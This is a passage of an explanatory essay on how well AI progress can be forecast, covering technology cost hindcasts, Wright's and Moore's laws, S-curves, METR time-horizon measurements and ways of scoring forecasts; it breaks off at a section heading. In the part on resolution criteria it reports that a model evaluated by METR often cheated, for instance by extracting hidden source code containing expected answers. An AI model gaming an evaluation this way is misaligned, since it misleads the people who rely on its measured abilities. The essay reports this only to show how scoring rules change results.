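Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) suggests why AI's abilities and economic effects can grow at such different speeds. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and the slower process in which people and organizations adopt those products and rearrange their work. Progress in the laboratory speeds up only invention. If a new ability takes six months to invent, two years to turn into a dependable product and ten years to spread, instant invention would shorten the total from 12.5 years to 12.

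Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory in the order of the work. That change required new buildings, skills and management, and it took about 40 years. Better motors could not have shortened it much.

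Errors slow adoption further where they can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the medical software company Epic that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed treatment, so some of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own judgment. Developers often find such faults only after a system is in use, so they have to expand its use slowly where a mistake can kill. Trust matters in ordinary business too. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, doubts that another record on METR's chart will persuade companies to hand over control.

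This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every point on METR's chart and still expect decades of gradual economic change. For that reason, Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, recommends that people who share their view watch market indicators, while his critics extrapolate the ability charts. This also makes their view hard to refute early, since a forecaster of sudden change might also expect slow adoption today.

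### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI reaches users over the existing internet, on devices they already own, so it does not need the equivalent of new factories. Many services also have a free version. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot is not the same as reorganizing work around it, and that early personal computers cost far more. Most surveys count both a person who asks one question a week and an engineer who runs agents all day as users. The low share of working hours spent using AI in the 2024 survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though that survey predates useful agents.

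The more serious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. An AI agent can rewrite old software, connect it to new systems and teach staff to use it, whereas people had to redesign factories for electric motors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that sufficiently capable systems would work like remote employees, so a company could take them on without rebuilding its procedures. He expected many firms to skip integrating weaker models, so the economic effect might arrive in a jump. On this view, modest productivity growth now is weak evidence about AI's economic effect over the next few years.

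OpenAI's September report gives a small example from the company itself. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions. But AI can spread more easily at OpenAI than almost anywhere else, because its staff build the tools, pay no outside supplier for them and can usually fix a mistake by rerunning the experiment.

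How far this extends to other organizations depends on what is slowing them down. If they mainly lack skilled people to install and adapt AI, better models will do that work, and adoption should speed up as models improve. If they are waiting for regulators, insurers, customers or years of safety evidence, more capable agents will help less. A hospital can have an agent connect a diagnostic program to its records in an afternoon, but it still has to wait months to learn whether its patients do better.

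## How well past trends have predicted other technologies

Most measurements of AI progress go back less than ten years, which is too short a period to show how often such trends continue. Older technologies have longer records, so researchers can test extrapolation on them with a hindcast, a forecast made using only data up to a past date.

### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts against past data for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept only those whose costs had clearly fallen. From each six-year stretch of data, they forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts.

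Their method uses nothing but past costs. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, the model is:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. An improving technology has a downward drift, and a drift of 0.50 means that the cost falls by about 39% a year. Farmer and Lafond made a forecast by starting from the latest cost and repeating the average yearly change of the preceding years.

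Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so shocks are permanent and accumulate. Someone who fits a straight line to a logarithmic chart instead assumes that costs will return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

It also gives a simple formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of the error (its average square) is:

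K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of year-to-year changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks. There is one independent shock a year, each with variance K², so over τ years they contribute K²τ. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, which gives K²τ²/m.

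More data reduces only the second term, which is the uncertainty about the trend itself. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the past record, m. Over longer horizons, the second term accounts for most of the uncertainty.

### How well the formula matched the errors

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but a typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 1.4 times as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that are not independent, since one year of unusually fast improvement tends to follow another. When they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the actual ones, within sampling error, at every horizon from one to 20 years.

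This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. Estimates directly from the cost data average about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. They think the true value probably differs between technologies. Still, there was no guarantee that a single adjustable number would fit the errors at all 20 horizons, and the pattern of errors stayed the same when they removed a random half of the technologies. Beyond 11 years, there is some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

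One of their real forecasts is now old enough to check. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Continuing that trend gives about 30 cents in 2023, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 15 to 62 cents. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a 2023 module cost of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt. The forecast and the 2023 cost are in dollars of different years, but correcting for that would change the result only slightly. Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% intervals.

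### Transistors and a fivefold yearly growth

Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on transistors, over which the natural logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year (the drift), with a standard deviation of 0.24 (K). Over ten years the drift adds up to 5, so the central forecast is that the cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The forecast error has a variance of 0.24² × (10 + 10²/38), or about 0.73. This gives a standard deviation of 0.85 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.3 either way, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the cost falls between 63-fold and 350-fold. If shocks carry over from one year to the next, as in the corrected model, the factor rises to about 3.1 and the range widens to between 47-fold and 470-fold.

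Forecasts are less certain for technologies that improve faster, because their costs also fluctuate more. A straight line fitted to Farmer and Lafond's data gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × drift, where K is the size of the fluctuations and drift is the rate of improvement. They know of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggest that faster improvement may require riskier investment. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also treats it as established that fluctuations grow in proportion to the rate of improvement.

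Suppose a quantity has grown fivefold a year, about as fast as AI training compute, and a forecaster has six years of data. The drift is the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61, so the straight line gives a K of 1.24. The central forecast is 625-fold growth (5⁴) over four years. The variance of the error is 1.24² × (4 + 4²/6), or about 10.3, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 25 either way. The likely range runs from 25-fold to more than 15,000-fold.

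This is an illustration, not an estimate of the uncertainty about AI. The fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year, and just five of the 53 had a drift above 0.12. The relation between speed and noise rests on those five at the fast end, and it already fails for transistors, where it gives a K of 0.40 instead of the actual 0.24. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data, K = e^(−0.68) × drift^0.72, which gives a very different answer for fivefold growth:

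| Source of K | K | Error of the four-year forecast, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.24 | 25 times |
| Curve | 0.71 | 6 times |
| Same as for transistors | 0.24 | 1.9 times |

The size of the error depends so heavily on K that a forecaster has to measure K from AI's own record. Six years of data give only a rough estimate, and errors in the estimated compute of individual models would make the trend look noisier than it is.

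### Wright's law

Moore's law, applied to costs, predicts that they fall steadily over time. In a 1936 study of airplanes, the engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In early studies the fall was about 20% per doubling. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If that is right, a government or company can lower a technology's cost by buying more of it, which would make no difference if cost depended only on time.

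Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws of technological progress on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A formula from William Nordhaus that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A formula with more adjustable constants can fit both the trend and the random variation in a short record.

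Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

Wright's law and Moore's law agree because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and costs fall with an exponent b, then costs fall at a steady rate of b × r a year, as under Moore's law. For transistors, b is 0.85 and r is 0.58, which gives an annual rate of 0.49, almost the same as the measured 0.50. Booms and slumps in production hardly change this rate, because one year's output is a small part of cumulative production.

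The laws give different predictions when the growth of production changes. If transistor production had grown half as fast, Wright's law would have predicted a yearly fall in cost of 22% instead of 39%, while Moore's law would have predicted 39% either way. Production growth may soon change in AI, because spending on AI chips can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. The historical record doesn't settle which law to use. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments greatly increased production for reasons unrelated to cost. The study suggests that higher demand lowers costs, but a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well.

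### Tests on computers, AI and adoption

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test on computer processors. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell inside the prediction intervals. But four years is a short test, and if prediction intervals are wide, even a poor forecast can pass.

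AI benchmark scores have proved harder to predict. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), researchers divided language models into four groups by release date. They fitted curves to the earlier groups and used them to predict the next group's scores on six benchmarks. The typical errors were:

| What the prediction used | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
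| Release date | 15 |
| Training compute | 10 |
| Elo rating, from head-to-head comparisons | 8 |
| Combined score on other benchmarks | 7 |

Like Wright's law, the better predictors require another forecast first, either of how much compute the next models will use or of how well they will do on other tests. The date is the only predictor known in advance, but it gave the worst predictions.

Unlike a technology's cost, its adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested adoption forecasts on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of actual adoption, even decades ahead and when adoption had reached only 5% of its final level. They suggest using their method for AI.

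That result required a method that drew on the history of many technologies. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to one young technology has to guess its ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that the standard techniques set the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve was visible, so a forecaster who uses them will tend to predict a slowdown too early. But all 120 technologies in the test had already matured, so it leaves out those that failed to catch on.

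### Which technologies the tests included

The cost studies have a similar bias. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data others had published, and 39 of their 53 technologies come from the chemical industry. They also kept only technologies that had improved, judging by the whole record, including the years their forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies would go on improving. Some of the 13 they excluded, such as crude oil and maize, are commodities that few people would expect to follow Moore's law. Others looked like promising technologies at the time, so leaving them out makes extrapolation look safer than it was.

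The three studies of Moore's and Wright's laws draw on much of the same database, and Farmer is an author of all three, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from published examples of falling costs and probably have a strong sample bias.

Most of the evidence concerns the cost of a countable unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, so it is most relevant to the price of computation and much less relevant to what AI systems can do. Even for ordinary goods, the unit can change. The data include television sets, which improved greatly in quality, but the studies still counted each as one set.

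### When trends break

Nuclear power is the best-known of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded. In their American data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose two- to threefold, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear costs rose as utilities built more reactors, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Extrapolating nuclear power's own rising costs would probably have been more accurate, but assuming that new technologies generally get cheaper would not have helped.

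Forecasters have also underestimated progress. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a comparison of six energy technologies found that costs fell faster than both experts and statistical models had predicted.

Computer chips show that a trend can end by one measure and continue by another. For decades, smaller transistors could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Clock speeds rose about 45% a year, from 25 megahertz on Intel's 486 chip in 1989 to 3.06 gigahertz on its Pentium 4 in 2002. At that rate, chips would have reached about 120 gigahertz by 2012. The fastest ordinary desktop chips ran at about 4 gigahertz that year, because higher speeds would have produced too much heat. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

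The error formula only just allows for failures of this size. If K is 0.30, the value the straight-line relation gives for such a drift, and shocks carry over, then the forecast for 2012 was wrong by about two standard deviations, and errors that large should occur about once in 20 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found several breaks in their own data but concluded that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

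The evidence of a slowdown is less clear for computing power per dollar. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, tentatively found slower improvement than usual but warned that the records were inconsistent. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that, from 1900 to 2023, each doubling took less time than the one before. But it adds only one graphics card to an older chart, which isn't enough to rule out a slowdown.

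Trends break partly because a long exponential trend usually combines many shorter ones. *The real cost of sequencing* describes such trends as overlapping S-curves, in which one innovation improves quickly and then slows while another takes over. If no successor is ready, the whole trend slows. An unusually good successor can speed it up. Around 2008, for example, laboratories adopted a new generation of DNA sequencing machines, and the cost of reading a genome fell far faster than before.

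A trend can also slow because part of a product's cost does not fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If turbines and these other costs each start as half of the total, the total falls by 2% a year at first, but by only about 0.7% a year after 40 years, when turbines are a much smaller share. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar power, for which both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12% a year, to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. Forecasters who divide a cost into its parts can predict such a slowdown while the total still appears to be on trend.

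## Why predictions of fast AI progress are hard to test

Several very different futures fit the short record of AI progress about equally well.

### An S-curve looks exponential at first

No quantity can grow exponentially forever. The usual model for growth that slows towards a limit is the logistic curve, the standard S-curve:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. At the turning point, t₀, y reaches half the ceiling and its yearly gains start to shrink. Long before t₀, the curve almost coincides with the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1 − y/L, so a logistic that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential. The last column of the table assumes an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest estimate for METR's time horizon.

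| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time left until the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 24 months |
| 10% | 10% | 11 months |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | none |

A gap of 10% is too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's. METR wrote in January 2026 that the 95% intervals for individual models had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the newest models. A logistic curve does not fall to half the value of its exponential until the turning point.

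Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better statistics can't solve this problem. Early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, because whatever will eventually slow the growth still has little effect. Some S-curves are exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, and for these even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half wouldn't show where the ceiling is.

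People who fit S-curves to early data tend to place the turning point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that later forecasts kept giving later turning points until the real turning point arrived. They also cite a July 2020 study that predicted COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. Little more than a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

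In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's turning point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimizes errors in its logarithm. By their measure, a 10% error in GPT-5's horizon counts almost 50 times as much as a 50% error in GPT-4's, so the newest models largely determine the fit.

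Another forecast multiplied two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. It nearly matched METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off, so hardly any result from the first five months after its publication could have shown which forecast was right.

The single S-curve soon failed. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed turning point. A logistic curve fitted to that turning point and horizon levels off below five hours, or at about six on METR's revised tasks, where GPT-5's horizon was three hours. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The low end of that interval was 5 hours, so the estimate alone didn't disprove the curve, but by November the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. The two-part forecast was little better, since Kinniment and colleagues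 found horizons still growing rapidly that month.

These failures don't refute S-curves in general. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the turning point by only a year, so someone who expects a plateau can raise the ceiling tenfold every year and never be refuted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) makes a similar complaint, that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become S-curves" is true but gives no date.

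The essay suggests assuming that a trend whose causes nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If AI has been on its present trend for seven years, this rule gives the trend an even chance of lasting seven more and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. But the result depends on when the trend began. If we date it from the first reasoning models, in September 2024, the chance in September 2026 that it ends within two years is 50% (1 − 2/4).

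### Eight curves and four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, not whether it would level off. It fitted eight curves, none of which had a ceiling, to each of four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The slowest curve was a single straight line, but even that means the time horizon itself grows exponentially, because the line is fitted to its logarithm. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

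Epoch AI scored the curves with hindcasts. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve scored best.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. It also had only about a year of data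 from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

The pair of lines describes the change well but wouldn't have predicted it, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to before September 2024. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them caused the acceleration.

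Curves that fit today's data equally well can lead to very different forecasts. METR gives the example of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. There is little data on this number, and changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI able to take over a company's coding from 2028 to 2050.

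### How long it takes to test a trend

Claims about growth rates are easier to test than claims about ceilings. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every 7 months and another expects them to double every 3.6 months. After a year, the first expects horizons to be 3.3 times as long, and the second expects them to be 10 times as long. We can tell who is right only if the measurement errors are small enough to distinguish these two results.

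METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13.2-fold range. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error was ln(13.2)/3.92, or about 0.66, on the natural log scale. This treats the interval as symmetric, though it extends further upwards.

Growth is the difference between two such measurements. If both are this uncertain and their errors are independent, the standard error of the growth is √2 × 0.66, or 0.93. The gap between the two forecasts grows by ln(10) − ln(3.3), or about 1.1, each year. The last column shows how often a standard test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would reject the 7-month trend if the 3.6-month trend were true.

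| Years | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 3.6-month doubling | Difference in standard errors | Chance of telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | 11 times | 100 times | 2.4 | 67% |
| 3 | 35 times | 1,000 times | 3.6 | 95% |

Two or three years are therefore enough to test a claim about the trend, even with very poor measurements. The wait may be shorter in practice. METR notes that measurement errors are partly shared between models, for example when a task is unusually easy for all of them, and shared errors cancel in a comparison. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference rises to 1.7 standard errors after one year and 3.4 after two.

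Using all the models in between also helps. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days (3.4 to 5.2 months). This interval excludes a doubling time of 7 months for the period. But the fit doesn't show that anyone forecast the trend successfully, because it uses past data and whoever chose 2023 as the starting point had already seen the results.

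The calculation covers only random errors. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In March 2026, METR tested how other choices affected the estimate. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions lowered the corrected estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved lowered it to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. Without those easy failures, the fitted curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

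More long tasks would make the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the intervals for recent models narrowed considerably. But if the faster trend is right, the tasks needed will soon be too long to be practical. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, in two years. At $50 an hour, timing one person on one such task would cost $60,000 and take more than half a year, during which the horizon would grow about fourfold.

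### Why claims about transformation are harder to test

Forecasts that AI will automate research or transform society rarely concern anything that people measure, and their key terms often have no agreed meaning. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would choose.

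The group's definition of an "Automated Coder" has the same difficulty. It is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show whether the Automated Coder had arrived.

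Older terms have become less useful as the technology has changed. Henry Papadatos of the French organization SaferAI told The Guardian that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go (reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, 2026). Today's systems are already fairly general, so people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

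People also use "timelines" for forecasts of different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post from November 2026, discusses forecasts of automated AI research, AI that can do every digital task, and AI systems taking control from people. Someone can expect the first in 2027 and the others much later without contradiction.

Forecasts for distant dates take longer to test, which gives forecasters time to change their minds. In early 2026, Antena 3 reported that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, around 2034. By November the group had brought its forecast for automated research forward to 2027. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, but a reader who checks only the last version before an event will overrate them, so each version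 needs to be dated and scored separately.

#### Too few independent results

A single event can hardly refute a moderate probability. If no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance has not been proved wrong, since events with that probability should fail to happen 40% of the time. A second forecaster who gave it a 40% chance would have given the actual outcome a 60% chance. That is 1.5 times the first forecaster's 40%, so the result would favor the second forecaster only slightly.

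Extreme probabilities are easier to test. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists the forecast among their failures. A rival forecast of 50% would have given this outcome ten times the probability. A reader who was initially 90% confident that the 5% forecast was the better informed of the two should have lowered that confidence to 47%. Even so, one in twenty events to which a perfect forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen.

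Judging a forecaster's calibration requires many results. Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to events that happen half the time. After about 20 independent questions, the number of events that happened would typically be about two standard errors below the forecast, just enough to notice. But questions about AI are seldom independent. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures when reasoning models appeared, so a forecaster who missed that one development would have been wrong on all three.

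If n questions have an average correlation of r, they contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions contain about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. If 20 forecasts were all too slow, or all too fast, they may therefore reflect one mistake about the general pace of AI rather than 20 separate ones.

#### Hidden evidence

Some of the best evidence about the pace of progress is inside AI companies. METR's study of Anthropic included several unreleased models, and the company redacted some of the study's key findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about the study (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), argues that the public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make this explanation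 hard to maintain. Two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about the same forecast because only one of them has seen the internal models.

Outside testers can't fully solve this problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR advises against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

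#### Forecasts that affect the outcome

People who believe a forecast may act on it and help make it true or false. Moore's law partly came true because chip companies planned around it. METR's time-horizon chart may have sped up AI progress in some ways and slowed it in others. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off, and investment pays for the computing power behind further progress. They also write that it helped inspire calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

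*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a race between the United States and China that ends, in one version, with AI killing everyone. The following month JD Vance, the American vice president, apparently referred to it in an interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. If governments find such a scenario convincing and slow AI down, its dates will turn out wrong, but that won't show that the reasoning was bad. If they speed AI up to win instead, the dates may turn out right because of the race that the forecasters hoped to prevent.

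### Remedies and their limits

#### Resolution criteria

Forecasters can agree in advance on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. The criteria need to name a source, a date and a procedure for awkward cases. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on such a rule. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

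| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A prediction of a 50-hour horizon by mid-2026 would have been false by the first rule and true by the other two. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement, so a usable question would also have to specify what happens if METR publishes no reliable estimate. This became a practical problem when METR stopped adding models to the chart.

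Strict criteria have drawbacks. Alexander complains that their wording can matter more than the event on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and on the forecasting site Metaculus. A narrow question can also fail to test the original claim. In 2025 METR extrapolated that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. It is much easier to check whether a model reaches a 50% horizon of 167 working hours on METR's tasks, but those tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require working with others.

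#### Intermediate signs

Forecasters can test a prediction about a distant event early if they also state what should happen on the way. *AI 2027* included many measurable predictions for 2025, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with what happened. They estimated that progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised the estimate to about 75%. But the result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

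Different signs can also conflict. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, but they also had a sign that events were behind schedule. Success on the early signs also doesn't show that the later, more dramatic steps will follow, because someone who expects better benchmark scores but slow economic change would make many of the same predictions for the first year.

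#### Scoring rules

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected score from saying 70% is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% to sound cautious raises it to 0.25.

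The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Higher scores are better. On the Millennium Problems question, a forecast of 5% scores −3.0 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.7. A forecast of zero would have scored minus infinity, which no later success could offset.

Scoring rules can't make up for a lack of independent results, and scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who answers only easy questions, such as whether AI companies will release new models next year, can get an excellent average. Comparisons are more informative if everyone answers the same questions at the same time. Even then, much of the difference in scores after 20 closely related questions may be luck.

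#### Bets

A bet forces two people to agree on a date and a test, and it discourages them from reinterpreting the forecast later. But it can take a long time to produce a result. In 2010 Timothy Lee, who wrote the article on METR's chart, bet his friend Ryan Avent about the future of autonomous vehicles, and Lee won when the bet came due 16 years later, in March 2026. Accepting an even bet also shows only that someone thinks their chance of winning is above 50%, so the bet can't distinguish a confident forecaster from a hesitant one.

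Bets work worst for the most extreme predictions. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they're right, and someone who bets that it will make everyone rich may care little about the winnings. To get around this, the skeptic can pay the believer now, and the believer can repay a larger sum if the event hasn't happened by a certain date. But then the skeptic has to trust the believer to have the money.

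#### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. For example, Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If people respond to the forecast by slowing AI development, the condition keeps it from being scored as wrong. But it also gives the forecasters a possible excuse, unless they specify what counts as substantial and as deliberate. If a company delays a model for two months of safety tests, the forecasters and their critics could both claim to be right.

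Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents in 2028 if governments slow AI development in 2027 than if they don't. That doesn't mean the slowdown would cause the accidents. Governments may be more likely to slow development after alarming incidents, and the dangerous models that caused those incidents could also cause the later accidents.

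Alexander discusses separating cause from coincidence by forecasting every combination of the other relevant circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions.

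Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because only one of the possible histories takes place. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about the growth of civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and replay it as often as they like to see the range of outcomes with and without the change. Nobody can replay the development of AI, so how well the results apply to it will remain partly a matter of judgment.

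## Famous predictions by individuals, scored in hindsight

Experts have predicted dates for AI achievements since the 1950s. Most of those dates have passed, so the predictions can be scored, but the score often depends on a prediction's exact wording and on who scores it.

### Simon and Minsky

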